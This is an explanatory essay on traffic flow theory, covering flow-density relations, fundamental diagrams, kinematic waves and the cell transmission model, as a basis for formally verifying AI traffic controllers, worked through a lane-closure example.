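# Traffic flow theory as a verified model of human drivers in aggregate

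## What it means to certify a traffic controller against a model of drivers

Traffic flow theory is the branch of traffic engineering that describes vehicles in aggregate. It covers how the speed of traffic depends on how full the road is, how a queue grows behind an obstruction, and how much traffic gets through a congested road. *Traffic Flow Theory* (Maerivoet and De Moor, 2008) dates the field's start as a mathematical subject to the 1950s. John Glen Wardrop applied statistics to traffic. Michael James Lighthill, Gerald Whitham and Paul Richards treated traffic as a fluid, while a group at General Motors' research laboratory wrote equations for how one driver follows another. From the 1960s, engineers used these ideas to control traffic, for instance by adjusting signal timings in response to it.

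AI systems now do some traffic control, and a group of AI safety researchers wants safety-critical AI systems to come with proofs of safety. Such a proof requires a mathematical model of whatever the system acts on. A traffic controller acts mostly on people, thousands of them an hour, each deciding how closely to follow and when to brake. Certifying the controller therefore means trusting a theory of drivers, and how far traffic flow theory can be trusted is less clear than its seventy years of use might suggest.

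### Flow, density and speed

The basic picture is the time-space diagram, which shows each vehicle as a line, with time on the horizontal axis and distance along the road on the vertical axis. A steeper line means a faster vehicle, and a horizontal line means a stopped one.

A vertical cut through the diagram shows the vehicles on the road at a single instant, as an aerial photograph does. If there are N vehicles on a length K of road, the density is N/K. A horizontal cut shows the vehicles passing a single place, which is what a wire loop in the road surface detects. If N vehicles pass in a time T, the flow is N/T.

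$$k = N/K \quad \text{(vehicles per kilometre)}, \qquad q = N/T \quad \text{(vehicles per hour)}$$

Density is one divided by the average spacing between cars, and flow is one divided by the average time between them. In a lane that carries 2,000 vehicles an hour at a density of 20 vehicles per kilometre, cars travel at 100 km/h and are, on average, 50 metres and 1.8 seconds apart.

Flow equals density times mean speed, q = kv. This is true by definition, however people drive, provided that v is the average over the cars on a stretch of road. Suppose each kilometre holds ten cars doing 60 km/h and ten doing 120. Their mean speed is 90, so the flow is 20 × 90 = 1,800 vehicles an hour. A roadside detector counts twice as many fast cars as slow ones, so the plain average of the speeds it records is 100. Dividing 1,800 by 100 gives a density of 18 cars per kilometre instead of 20. Wardrop showed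 that using the detector's plain average always underestimates density unless everyone drives at the same speed.

Density is also the hardest of these quantities to measure. The simplest loop detectors record only the share of time that a vehicle covers them, and engineers convert that to a density by assuming an average vehicle length. A guarantee stated in terms of density therefore depends on that estimate, even if the model of drivers is correct.

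A microscopic traffic model follows individual cars and gives each driver a rule for speeding up and slowing down. A macroscopic model tracks only the density, flow and mean speed of traffic at each place and time. According to *Multi-Scale Simulation of Complex Systems* (2023), it is not easy to derive the large-scale structure from the small-scale rules. People who want proofs mostly start with a macroscopic model, since one number per stretch of road is far easier to reason about than the position and speed of every car on it. This requires an extra assumption called the fundamental diagram, which relates flow to density and is based on measurement, not on a law of motion.

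### What the controllers do

A traffic controller can change only a few things: how long a signal stays green, how quickly a ramp meter (a signal on a slip road) releases cars onto a motorway, the speed limit shown on overhead signs, and which route it tells drivers about.

The AI's authority over those levers varies. Google's Project Green Light only recommends changes to existing signal plans, which it bases on traffic patterns modeled from Google Maps driving trends, and city engineers can then implement them. According to Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025), it covered 114 intersections in Boston and was live in 18 cities. Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* reported that Vancouver started a pilot in July 2026. In Beijing's Haidian district, the software changes the lights itself. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%*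 (2026) describes a system at 19 intersections that generates about 200 signal plans within 50 seconds and adds between 1 and 15 seconds of green when a junction is congested. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes a learned policy that also acts directly, setting speed limits on a 17-mile corridor of Interstate 24 near Nashville with 67 electronic speed-limit gantries and more than 160,000 vehicles a day.

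Signals that adapt to traffic are still the exception in the US. In Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*, the engineer Aleksandar Stevanovic puts their share at 4 to 5 percent.

Operators of such systems mostly publish averages. Israel's state road company has some 170 adaptive signals, and Globes' *The solution for Israel's jammed roads* gives the company's figure for a sample of 25 junctions, an average saving of 25 seconds per vehicle over the day. That figure may well be right, but an average can't rule out a queue that, on one bad afternoon, backs up through the previous junction and blocks it.

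### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes what that evidence would consist of. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces, in checkable form, a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model or, failing that, a sound bound on the probability that it doesn't.

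Under their definition, the world model should also include every future effect of the system and its environment that bears on the specification and, "if feasible", should over-approximate those effects conservatively. For traffic, most of the difficulty lies in meeting this requirement. An over-approximation allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more, so if nothing it allows breaks the specification, nothing the real system does will break it either.

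Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They propose a nondeterministic model, which lists a set of ways a person might behave without committing to one. The verifier then has to check that the specification holds for all of them. A traffic model of this kind would give a range for how hard the driver in the middle lane might brake.

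They also grade world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide. At level 3, human experts have fully audited a causal model. At level 4, someone has proved that the model is a sound abstraction of physical laws. A traffic model can probably reach level 3 at most, since no one derives a following distance from physics. But the scheme lets a single system mix levels, with strict models for the engineering and looser ones for the social part, and traffic has both parts.

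### Why drivers in bulk look promising

Cars do not appear or vanish between junctions. On a stretch without ramps, count the vehicles going in and the vehicles coming out, and the difference is the number inside. Coogan, Arcak and Belta (2016), in *Formal Methods for Control of Traffic Flow*, build their model on this. For each stretch of road, or link,

$$x[t+1] = x[t] - \text{outflow} + \text{inflow},$$

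where x is the number of vehicles on the link. The outflow is whichever is smaller: what the vehicles on the link would send forward if nothing stood in their way (demand), or what the road ahead has room to accept (supply). A red light sets it to zero, and a ramp meter caps the demand. The update itself is arithmetic. Drivers enter through the demand and supply curves, and through the shares that turn each way at a junction, which is a much smaller opening for human oddity than most models of people have to leave.

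Data are plentiful too by the standards of social science, since some detectors report every minute. Differences between drivers may also average out. If following distances vary independently by 30 percent from driver to driver, the average over 250 drivers varies by only about 2 percent.

Drivers do not act independently, since each reacts to the car in front and rain slows everyone at once. Adding more drivers does not shrink the errors they share. Maerivoet and De Moor treat car and driver as a single unit and leave out the psychology, arguing that including it makes the equations far more complex. That simplification is reasonable for making a useful forecast but riskier for a proof.

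### The test road

Take a motorway with three identical lanes and the following numbers.

| | One lane | Two lanes | Three lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free speed (km/h) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Capacity (veh/h) | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Density at capacity (veh/km) | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Jam density, traffic at a standstill (veh/km) | 120 | 240 | 360 |
| Backward wave speed (km/h) | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The backward wave speed is how fast a change inside a queue, such as cars starting to move again, travels back against the traffic.

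The inflow is 4,500 vehicles an hour. That is three quarters of capacity, so everybody drives at 100 km/h and each kilometre holds 45 vehicles across the three lanes. Then one lane closes. An exit lies 3 km upstream of the closure, and the specification is that the queue must not reach it within 30 minutes. If "queue" means congested traffic, denser than the 60 vehicles per kilometre at which three lanes run at capacity, the specification reads

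$$k(\text{exit}, t) \le 60 \ \text{veh/km} \quad \text{for } 0 \le t \le 30 \text{ minutes}.$$

The exit matters because a queue blocking it also traps drivers who never meant to pass the closure. Coogan and colleagues include this blocking in their model and note that observers have found it even on wide freeways.

Conservation of vehicles gives part of the answer. The two open lanes carry at most 4,000 vehicles an hour, so at least 500 an hour accumulate, which makes at least 250 after half an hour. For 250 extra vehicles to fit into less than 3 km, each kilometre of queue has to hold at least 83 more than the 45 it held before, or about 128 in total and 43 per lane. Counting cars at the entrance cannot show whether drivers crawling towards a lane closure pack together that tightly, or whether they get through the two open lanes at 4,000 an hour, because both depend on how drivers behave.

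Data from a real road give some reason for caution. Maerivoet and De Moor show counts from April 2003 for the three-lane E40 in Belgium, taken at two detector stations 8.1 km apart. Shortly after 11:00 the flow fell to about 2,500 vehicles an hour, compared with a normal 4,500, and speeds dropped from 110 km/h to between 20 and 60. The queue lasted until about 12:30. They infer that an incident probably blocked part of the road, but the counts do not show how many lanes, so the comparison with the test road is loose. Still, a certificate that assumed 4,000 vehicles an hour would not have applied that morning.

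The range of outflows the model allows has to come from evidence about drivers, and it has to be narrow enough that a useful controller can pass. A very cautious range would be anything from zero to 4,000 vehicles an hour. With zero outflow, 4,500 arriving vehicles an hour fill the 3 km bumper to bumper in under 13 minutes, so only a controller that turned most of the traffic away could pass. Coogan and colleagues note more generally that when a model allows too much that cannot actually happen, the search for a controller may find none.

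### Three questions to ask of a certificate

Whether the proof holds in the model is a mathematical question, and it is tractable for stream models. Coogan and colleagues call their traffic equations "the real system" to distinguish them from the coarser, finite version that the algorithm searches. Their over-approximation covers the step from the finite version to the equations, but the theorem does not cover the step from the equations to actual road traffic.

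A model can pass every formal check and still describe the wrong thing. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reports that 134 of 135 game models written by language models passed a mechanical audit, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. Those games were small and discrete, and traffic models have decades of measurement behind them. Yet Maerivoet and De Moor complain that most of the many traffic models introduced after 1990 came with no thought about whether the phenomena in them occurred on real roads.

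Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each time step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the test road's half hour is divided into one-minute steps and ε is 1 percent, the guarantee is 74 percent. Raising it to 99 percent requires an ε of about one in 3,000. A good curve fit does not supply ε, because it gives the typical error, whereas ε is how often traffic does something the model excluded.

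A model that fits past traffic may not fit once the controller acts, because the drivers who produced last year's data were responding to last year's signs. If the controller posts 60 km/h where the limit was 100, some drivers will slow down, some will ignore it, and a few will leave at the exit. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of models that AI systems use for planning and control, concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety, because errors also enter through action and feedback. Dalrymple and colleagues also use drivers to show how a safety assessment can expire. A million safe test miles by an autonomous car support a claim about its failure rate only until people get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

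Their partial remedy is to watch the running system for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and to have a trustworthy backup take over if those signs appear, since some controllers can't just be shut off. On the test road, the monitor would need only a detector just past the closure and an alarm that sounds if the outflow drops well below 4,000 vehicles an hour. But it takes a few minutes of counts to tell a real drop from a chance lull, and the queue keeps growing towards the exit in the meantime.

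## The fundamental diagram: how speed depends on density

Counting cars on the test road left one number unknown, which is how tightly drivers pack together behind the lane closure. Engineers get this number from the fundamental diagram, an assumption about drivers that they combine with an equation that doesn't depend on how drivers behave.

### One equation short

For a very short piece of road without ramps and a very short time, the conservation of vehicles becomes

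$$\frac{\partial k}{\partial t} + \frac{\partial q}{\partial x} = 0.$$

The first term is how fast density rises at a place, and the second is how fast flow increases along the road. If more vehicles leave a stretch of road than enter it, the number on it falls by the difference, so density falls. A ramp adds a term for the vehicles that join or leave. The equation holds regardless of how the vehicles are driven or whether a human is driving them.

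The conservation equation can't predict anything on its own because it has two unknowns, flow and density. Adding q = kv doesn't help, since it introduces a third, speed. In 1955 Lighthill and Whitham supplied the missing equation by assuming that the flow at any point depends only on the density there. The physicist Boris Kerner, in *Three-Phase Traffic Theory and Highway Capacity*, quotes them as calling this the "fundamental hypothesis of the theory", which he rejects. If flow depends only on density, so does speed, which gives v = V(k) and q = kV(k). The function V then describes all the driver behaviour in the model.

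### The shape of the curve

Bruce Greenshields proposed the earliest version in 1935. Speed falls in a straight line from the free speed v_f on an empty road to zero at the jam density k_j:

$$v = v_f\left(1 - \frac{k}{k_j}\right), \qquad q = v_f\,k\left(1 - \frac{k}{k_j}\right).$$

Flow is then a parabola that peaks at half the jam density, where cars travel at half the free speed, so capacity is v_f k_j / 4. With the test road's free speed of 100 km/h and jam density of 120 vehicles per kilometre, capacity is 3,000 vehicles an hour per lane instead of 2,000. The two open lanes could carry 6,000, and the closure would cause no queue. Setting the jam density to 80 lowers the capacity to 2,000, but then each car in a standing queue takes up 12.5 metres of road.

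The parabola also mispredicts how queues move. The slope of the flow-density curve is the speed at which a small change in density travels along the road. At jam density the slope of the parabola is −v_f, so when a standing queue starts to move, the point where cars begin moving would travel back through the queue at 100 km/h. *Three-phase traffic theory and two-phase models with a fundamental diagram* (Treiber, Kesting and Helbing, 2010) reports that disturbances in congested traffic on real freeways typically travel back at 15 to 20 km/h. This speed depends on the country and the mix of vehicles, but not on the type of congestion.

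If the wave speed is the same at every congested density, that side of the curve must be a straight line. The triangular diagram has one straight line for free traffic and another for congested traffic, with w as the backward wave speed:

$$q = \begin{cases} v_f\,k & \text{for } k \le k_c \\ w\,(k_j - k) & \text{for } k \ge k_c \end{cases} \qquad k_c = \frac{w\,k_j}{v_f + w}, \qquad \text{capacity} = v_f\,k_c.$$

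For one lane of the test road, the critical density k_c is 20 × 120 / 120 = 20 vehicles per kilometre and capacity is 2,000 vehicles an hour, as in the table of the road's fixed numbers. If the two open lanes pass 4,000 vehicles an hour, so does the three-lane queue behind them. On the falling line, whose meaning some economists dispute, the density of that queue is 360 − 4,000/20 = 160 vehicles per kilometre across the three lanes. This is above the specification's minimum of 128, so on this curve the queue stays short of the exit.

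Drivers on the triangle keep to 100 km/h until the road reaches capacity exactly, which is hard to believe. Michel Van Aerde's curve of 1995 rounds off the corner. It gives density as a function of speed:

$$k = \frac{1}{c_1 + \dfrac{c_2}{v_f - v} + c_3\,v}.$$

The denominator is the average spacing between drivers who travel at speed v. It has a fixed part, a part that grows in proportion to speed, and a part that grows without limit as drivers approach the free speed. The three constants let an engineer choose the speed at capacity separately from the free speed, capacity and jam density. If the test road keeps its usual values of these quantities and drivers do 80 km/h at capacity, a queue that carries 4,000 vehicles an hour holds about 179 vehicles per kilometre, 12 percent more than on the triangular diagram.

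Many other models have been proposed. Wu's model, which *Automatic fitting procedure for the fundamental diagram* fits to detector data, has separate values for the capacity of free traffic and the discharge from a queue. After 85 years of proposals, it was still unclear which model fits measured data best, partly for lack of data. *Fitting Empirical Fundamental Diagrams of Road Traffic*, by Bramich, Menendez and Ambühl, reviewed these proposals and compared many of the models on an extensive data set. A model by Sun and colleagues, which has no preset formula, clearly did best.

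### Where the points come from

Most points on a measured diagram come from loop detectors. For a simple loop that vehicles cover for a share o of the time (the occupancy), and an average effective length ℓ (the vehicle plus the loop), density is

$$k = o/\ell.$$

An occupancy of 14 percent and an effective length of 7 metres give a density of 20 vehicles per kilometre. If more trucks raise the average effective length to 8 metres, the same occupancy corresponds to a density of 17.5, but the calculation still gives 20 unless someone updates the length setting.

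Other detectors also measure speed, and engineers divide flow by speed to get density. Treiber and colleagues note that engineers still usually take the plain average of the speeds recorded over a minute, despite the bias that Wardrop pointed out. A monitor at the exit that used this average would sound its alarm late.

Leslie Edie's definitions avoid the problem by measuring over an area of the time-space diagram. Take a stretch of one lane 500 metres long and watch it for one minute. Add up the distance that all vehicles cover inside this box, and the time they spend in it. Then

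$$q = \frac{\text{total distance}}{\text{length} \times \text{duration}}, \qquad k = \frac{\text{total time}}{\text{length} \times \text{duration}}, \qquad v = \frac{\text{total distance}}{\text{total time}}.$$

If vehicles on a 500-metre stretch of road travel a total of 10 kilometres and spend a total of half an hour there during one minute, the flow is 1,200 vehicles an hour, the density is 60 vehicles per kilometre and the speed is 20 km/h. These values satisfy q = kv (flow equals density times speed) exactly, however the traffic moved during that minute. But the calculation requires the path of every vehicle, which cameras and drones can record but loop detectors can't.

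Even perfect measurements scatter if conditions change within the averaging interval. Suppose a lane carries free traffic for half a minute, at 10 vehicles per kilometre and 1,000 vehicles an hour, then congested traffic for the next half minute, at 100 per kilometre and 400 an hour. Both states lie exactly on the triangle, but their average, 55 vehicles per kilometre and 700 an hour, lies well below it. At that density the triangle gives 1,300 an hour. A detector that divides the same minute's flow by the plain average of the vehicles' speeds would report a density of about 10 vehicles per kilometre.

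Cassidy (1998), in *Bivariate relations in nearly stationary highway traffic*, tested how much of the scatter disappears when traffic is steady. He plotted running totals of vehicles and of occupancy against time, where a straight stretch indicates steady traffic, and found sustained periods of this kind. Flow and occupancy averaged over each period followed a well-defined, reproducible relation, but some of the points fell off the curve when he averaged over consecutive intervals of fixed length instead.

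This is good evidence that a stable relation exists, but it is less useful to a verifier because Cassidy's method sets aside periods when traffic is changing, including those when a queue is growing towards an exit. Shortening the interval reduces the mixing but adds noise. TU Delft's *Microscopic flow characteristics* explains that measured flow varies more over shorter periods, even in stationary traffic. At 1,500 vehicles an hour, a one-minute count averages 25 vehicles and, if they arrive at random, typically differs from that average by about 5.

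### How far the points lie from the curve

Free traffic follows a density-flow curve far more closely than congested traffic does. *A comparison of data-fitted first order traffic models* (2012) describes an almost perfect relation between density and flow at low densities and a significant spread at higher ones, and calls both patterns typical of highways worldwide.

In *A Semiparametric Framework for Stochastic Fundamental Diagram Modeling*, Chi, Ma and colleagues (2026) modelled traffic on a 200-metre stretch of the Shanghai Inner Ring Road, which drones filmed for three hours one morning. In one of the models they fitted for comparison, the spread in speed is about 10 percent in free flow and about 27 percent at the estimated density of maximum flow, 49 vehicles per kilometre per lane. Their best model predicts flow with an average error of 172 vehicles an hour per lane, or 17 percent,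 and speed with an average error of 3.6 km/h. A model built around the Greenshields line is only a little worse on flow, at 21 percent. The measurements are averages over single seconds, so some of the error is noise from the short intervals.

The curve also changes from place to place. In *Empirical analysis of the variability in the flow-density relationship for smart motorways*, Kalair and Connaughton (2019) fitted the common shapes to 74 days of minute-by-minute data from each of 64 sections of London's M25. The triangular diagram and a smoothed version of it consistently had the smallest errors. But the best-fitting parameters differed by location and fell into three types, which correspond to how often and how badly traffic breaks down there. Someone certifying a controller for one section therefore could not use the parameters from another.

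Traffic on the M25 was usually either clearly free or clearly congested. This makes the scatter look worse on a plot than it is, because the stray points are rare. But it also means there are fewer observations between the two states, near the top of the curve, where a controller would try to hold traffic to maximize flow.

The fundamental diagram also differs with the posted speed limit. On one M25 section, the centre of the congested points was at about 90 vehicles per kilometre under a 40 mph limit and about 45 under a 70 mph limit. The centre of the free points differed much less in absolute terms. Operators post 40 mph when traffic is already bad, so the data can't separate the effect of the limit from the effect of the conditions that prompted it. The designer of a speed-limit controller needs to know the effect of the limit alone.

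Speeds tend to equalise across lanes once a road is congested, so differences between lanes matter less in a queue than in free traffic. Treiber and colleagues therefore average over lanes. Trucks matter more. A jam density of 120 vehicles per kilometre leaves 8.3 metres for each vehicle, but if one vehicle in five is a truck that takes up 17 metres, the jam density falls to 99. *Revisiting the empirical fundamental relationship of traffic flow for highways* (2021) lists weather, mixed vehicles, driver behaviour and random demand among the common explanations for scatter. Drivers fleeing a wildfire also shift the curve, and city districts have a diagram of their own.

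A controller's model needs a curve that not only fits the data points well but also correctly predicts how traffic changes from minute to minute. In *Specifications of fundamental diagrams for dynamic traffic modeling*, Chow, Li and Gkiotsalitis say that empirical validation of diagrams for this purpose is limited.

### A band in place of a curve

A stochastic fundamental diagram gives a probability distribution of flow or speed at each density. In *Unraveling Stochastic Fundamental Diagrams with Empirical Knowledge*, Lei, Gong and Yang (2024) point out that flow may vary widely at the density with the highest average flow, so that the road sometimes carries very little traffic. They recommend that traffic controllers aim for a density where flow is fairly high on average and varies little.

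Their own model uses Gaussian process regression, which learns a curve and its uncertainty from data without a preset formula. Giving it a classical curve such as Greenshields' as a starting point helped only when the sample was small and the data fairly clean. *Effect of stochastic transition in the fundamental diagram of traffic flow* (Siqueira, 2014) instead derives both the curve and its variance from the way vehicles switch between speeds, and reproduces data from Interstate 80 near San Francisco reasonably well.

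Chi and colleagues fix the average flow and its spread at zero on an empty road and at jam density, and use a small neural network to model both at the densities in between. Their model allows the flow at each density to be distributed asymmetrically around its average. That seems right, since mixing free and congested traffic pulls points below the curve and never above it. Ordinary least-squares fitting assumes symmetric errors, which observations often contradict, according to *Learning to Learn the Macroscopic Fundamental Diagram* (2025).

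One of the rival models that Chi and colleagues tested takes a fixed curve and makes its parameters random. In heavy congestion, the observations consistently fell outside its 99 percent band because the underlying curve was too high, and randomising the parameters widened the band without bringing it down to the data. The Gaussian process models had the opposite fault of very wide bands at high density, because they had few observations there, and converting speed to flow widened the bands further.

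The new model's bands cover most of the observations, but the paper's five error measures do not include the number that fall inside the bands, which is the figure a verifier most needs. The test data also came from the same three hours as the training data, so they cannot be used to judge how well the bands hold under other conditions, such as on a rainy Friday.

### Kerner's objection

All these models treat scatter as variation around a curve. In Kerner's three-phase theory, congested traffic has no such curve, even if the drivers are identical and the traffic is perfectly steady.

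Kerner's theory divides congestion into wide moving jams and synchronized flow. A wide moving jam travels back along the road, and its front, where drivers accelerate away, keeps the same average speed even when the jam passes through other bottlenecks. Synchronized flow is all other congestion. It keeps moving, speeds tend to match across lanes, and its front usually stays fixed at the bottleneck. Kerner argues that a driver in synchronized flow who can't overtake matches the speed of the car ahead and accepts any gap within a range. The steady states then fill a two-dimensional region of the flow-density plane, so many speeds are possible at a given density and many densities at a given speed.

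He argues that a measured diagram can't prove that steady traffic follows a curve. The diagram's points are averages over congestion that varies along the road and over time, whereas the curve describes steady traffic, which hardly ever occurs on congested roads. He therefore calls the curve "only a hypothesis". That is fair, but the steady states in his region are hypothetical too, as he says himself, so he has to argue from the patterns that each theory predicts.

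Treiber and colleagues simulated a freeway with an on-ramp, using several models that have a single curve. By adjusting the parameters, they produced the patterns that Kerner had claimed for his theory. One of these is the pinch effect, in which steady congestion forms near the ramp and small disturbances grow into wide jams further upstream. They then tested a model by Kerner and Sergey Klenov in which the time gap between steadily moving cars can lie anywhere between a minimum and some multiple of it. When they set the multiple to one, which reduces the region to a curve, the model still produced essentially the same patterns.

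This last result seems the most damaging to Kerner's theory, because it suggests that the region has little effect in his own model. Treiber and colleagues attribute the scatter to differences between drivers and vehicles, to noise and partly to the measurement process. They add that data from wide moving jams also scatter considerably, although Kerner's theory suggests a line there. But they compared patterns mostly by their general appearance, and they say that deciding between the theories would require a statistical comparison on new data.

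In his later work, Kerner answers by pointing to how congestion begins. Free traffic at a bottleneck can keep flowing after small disturbances but break down after a large one, and the same bottleneck can break down spontaneously on one day and because of an arriving jam on another. He holds that this breakdown leads straight to a wide moving jam in single-curve models but to synchronized flow at the bottleneck on real roads, so matching the later patterns is not enough. Treiber and colleagues' simulations include free traffic that becomes congested only after a large disturbance, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as the same phenomenon. *Microscopic driving theory with non-hypothetical congested steady state* (2013) reports that some single-curve models can reproduce three-phase findings, and that supporters of the theory have criticised some of those models.

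The dispute matters for a safety proof because it affects how long traffic can stay away from the curve. If the scatter is independent noise, it mostly cancels out over half an hour, but if Kerner is right, a whole queue could settle at one edge of the region and stay there. A verifier can cover both accounts by treating the region as a set of permitted states and assuming that traffic may stay at the worst edge indefinitely.

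### What a wider band costs

On the test road, the lower edge is the worst case. If traffic flow at a given density is lower than the curve predicts, a queue carrying 4,000 vehicles an hour must be less dense and therefore longer. The table assumes that the two open lanes keep passing 4,000 vehicles an hour and that the curve is triangular.

| Lower edge of the band, below the curve | Thinnest possible queue (veh/km) | Longest queue after 30 minutes (km) | Largest inflow that keeps it within 3 km (veh/h) |
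|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 160 | 2.2 | 4,680 |
| 10% | 138 | 2.7 | 4,550 |
| 20% | 110 | 3.8 | 4,400 |
| 30% | 74 | 8.5 | 4,190 |

With the actual inflow of 4,500, the proof holds without any control as long as the band extends no more than about 14 percent below the curve. With a 20 percent band, the controller has to hold back about 100 vehicles an hour, and with a 30 percent band about 300, though on most days the drivers would have packed tightly enough without it. The average error in Shanghai, 17 percent, exceeds the 14 percent limit. Averaging over a whole queue and half an hour would reduce the error if it is noise, but perhaps not by much if Kerner is right.

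A narrow band places little burden on drivers but needs more evidence. If n independent trials produce no exception, the usual rule of thumb puts the true rate of exceptions below 3/n with 95 percent confidence. A 99 percent guarantee for the half hour requires a failure rate of at most one in 3,000 per minute, and showing this would take 9,000 independent minutes without an exception. The M25 data contain over 100,000 minutes per section, but most of them may be free traffic, and neighbouring minutes in the same queue are far from independent.

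Stating the coverage for whole half-hours makes more sense. Supporting a claim that 99 percent of congested half-hours at a site stay inside the band then requires observing about 300 separate queues without an exception. At one queue per weekday, that takes about 60 weeks, and the count would have to start again if the lane layout or the policy for posting speed limits changed.

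## Kinematic waves: how queues grow and clear

The fundamental diagram gives the density of a queue, but the specification for the test road concerns the exit during the first 30 minutes. Predicting when a queue will reach a given place requires combining the fundamental diagram with the conservation equation. Engineers call this combination the kinematic wave model, or the LWR model after Lighthill, Whitham and Richards.

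### How fast the tail moves

If flow depends only on density, then flow changes along the road only where density does. Replacing ∂q/∂x in the conservation equation with the slope of the flow-density curve times ∂k/∂x gives

$$\frac{\partial k}{\partial t} + \frac{dq}{dk}\,\frac{\partial k}{\partial x} = 0.$$

Density is now the only unknown, so a small change in density travels at the slope of the curve, dq/dk. On the test road, the slope is 100 km/h in free traffic, so a cluster of cars keeps its shape and moves along with the cars. In a queue it is −20 km/h, the backward wave speed. Lighthill and Whitham's *On kinematic waves* (1955) borrows the method from theories of river floods and supersonic projectiles. It points out that the waves never travel faster than the cars, which means that drivers respond only to what happens ahead of them.

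Where thin traffic runs into dense traffic, density jumps and the equation no longer applies, because a jump has no slope. Conservation still determines how fast the jump moves. Suppose it moves at speed s, with flow q₁ and density k₁ behind it and q₂ and k₂ ahead. Cars reach it at a rate of q₁ − sk₁ and leave it at a rate of q₂ − sk₂. A jump has no length and can't hold any cars, so the two rates are equal, and

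$$s = \frac{q_2 - q_1}{k_2 - k_1}.$$

A jump in traffic density moves along the road at a speed equal to the change in flow across the jump divided by the change in density. Lighthill and Whitham called such a jump a shock wave, after the shock waves in gases.

On the test road, 4,500 vehicles an hour arrive at a density of 45 vehicles per kilometre. The queue behind the lane closure carries 4,000 an hour at a density of 160, so

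$$s = \frac{4{,}000 - 4{,}500}{160 - 45} = \frac{-500}{115} \approx -4.3 \ \text{km/h}.$$

The tail of the queue moves back at about 4.3 km/h. After 30 minutes it is 2.2 km upstream of the closure, about 800 metres short of the exit, so the specification is met. If the lane stayed closed, the queue would reach the exit after 41 minutes.

Counting vehicles confirms the result. The queue holds about 348 vehicles, on a stretch that held about 98 before the closure. The difference of 250 matches the excess of arrivals over departures. The queue's length depends on all the vehicles in it, including those that would have been on that stretch anyway, so dividing only the 250 extra vehicles by the queue's density gives a length that is too short, 1.6 km.

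### After the lane reopens

Suppose the lane reopens at exactly 30 minutes. Cars at the head of the queue now leave at the three-lane capacity of 6,000 an hour, at 60 vehicles per kilometre. The same formula gives the speed of the boundary between the cars that have moved off and those still crawling:

$$\frac{6{,}000 - 4{,}000}{60 - 160} = -20 \ \text{km/h}.$$

Meanwhile the tail keeps moving back at 4.3 km/h, because drivers are still joining the queue. The boundary catches up with the tail about 8 minutes later, 2.8 km upstream of the closure. The last delayed car passes the closure site at 40 minutes. This also agrees with a count, since the road now discharges 1,500 more vehicles an hour than arrive, so it clears the backlog of 250 in 10 minutes.

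So the queue comes closest to the exit after the closure has ended and the 30 minutes in the specification have run out. To keep the queue from ever reaching the exit, the road crew has to reopen the lane within about 32 minutes, even though the tail is then only 2.3 km back. Someone who wrote the specification around the closure's duration could easily miss this.

The triangular diagram simplifies how drivers leave a queue. With a rounded curve like Lighthill and Whitham's, drivers brake suddenly when they reach dense traffic but regain speed gradually as they leave it. With the triangular diagram, they change speed abruptly in both cases.

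### The cell transmission model

Engineers can draw shock paths by hand for one closure on one road, but for anything larger they usually want a model that a computer can run. Carlos Daganzo's *The Cell Transmission Model. Part I* (1992), a report published as a journal article in 1994, divides the road into short cells and counts the vehicles in each one at every time step.

As in Coogan and colleagues' model, the number of vehicles that cross from one cell to the next is the smaller of the upstream cell's demand and the downstream cell's supply. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) calls these the sending flow, S, and the receiving flow, R. For a cell with n vehicles, room for N at a standstill, and a capacity of Q vehicles per tick,

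$$S = \min(n,\; Q), \qquad R = \min\!\left(Q,\; \frac{w}{v_f}\,(N - n)\right).$$

The factor w/v_f appears because a gap in a queue travels backwards at a limited speed, so a cell cannot fill all its free space in one time step.

With a tick of 36 seconds and cells of 1 km, a cell's vehicle count equals its density per km. On the test road, capacity is 60 vehicles per tick, the inflow is 45, and the closure lets 40 through. In the first tick after the lane closes, the last cell before the closure holds 45 vehicles and could send all of them, but only 40 get through. The cell could receive 60 vehicles, and 45 arrive, so it ends the tick with 50.

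| Vehicles in the cell | 2–3 km upstream | 1–2 km upstream | 0–1 km upstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane closes | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| After 1 tick | 45 | 45 | 50 |
| After 18 ticks (10.8 min) | 45 | 45 | 135 |
| After 50 ticks (30 min) | 68 | 157 | 160 |
| Exact solution at 30 min | 65 | 160 | 160 |

Once the last cell holds 135 vehicles, it can receive only 45 per tick, and the queue starts to spill into the cell behind it. After 50 ticks the count in each cell is close to the exact solution, and the total matches it exactly because the update never creates or loses a vehicle.

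However, the cell that ends at the exit now has a density of 68 vehicles per kilometre, above the specified limit of 60. A verifier checking this cell would report a violation, although the tail of the queue is 800 metres away. With 250-metre cells, those near the exit still have a density of 45. The false alarm errs on the side of safety, but it results entirely from the choice of cell length.

Cell length also limits the tick. *Open Traffic Models* (2019), which describes a traffic simulation framework, gives the Courant-Friedrichs-Lewy condition, which says that no vehicle at top speed may cross a whole cell in one tick. At 100 km/h a car covers 1 km in 36 seconds, so the example only just complies. With 500-metre cells and the same tick, 45 vehicles in free-flowing traffic would have to leave a cell that holds 22.5.

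Daganzo sets the cell length equal to the distance a car covers in one tick, so shortening the cells from 1 km to 250 metres means four times as many cells and four times as many ticks, or 16 times the computation. *A link queue model of network traffic flow* (2012) notes that matching cell length to that distance isn't always feasible in a real network, and that numerical errors grow as cells get longer than it.

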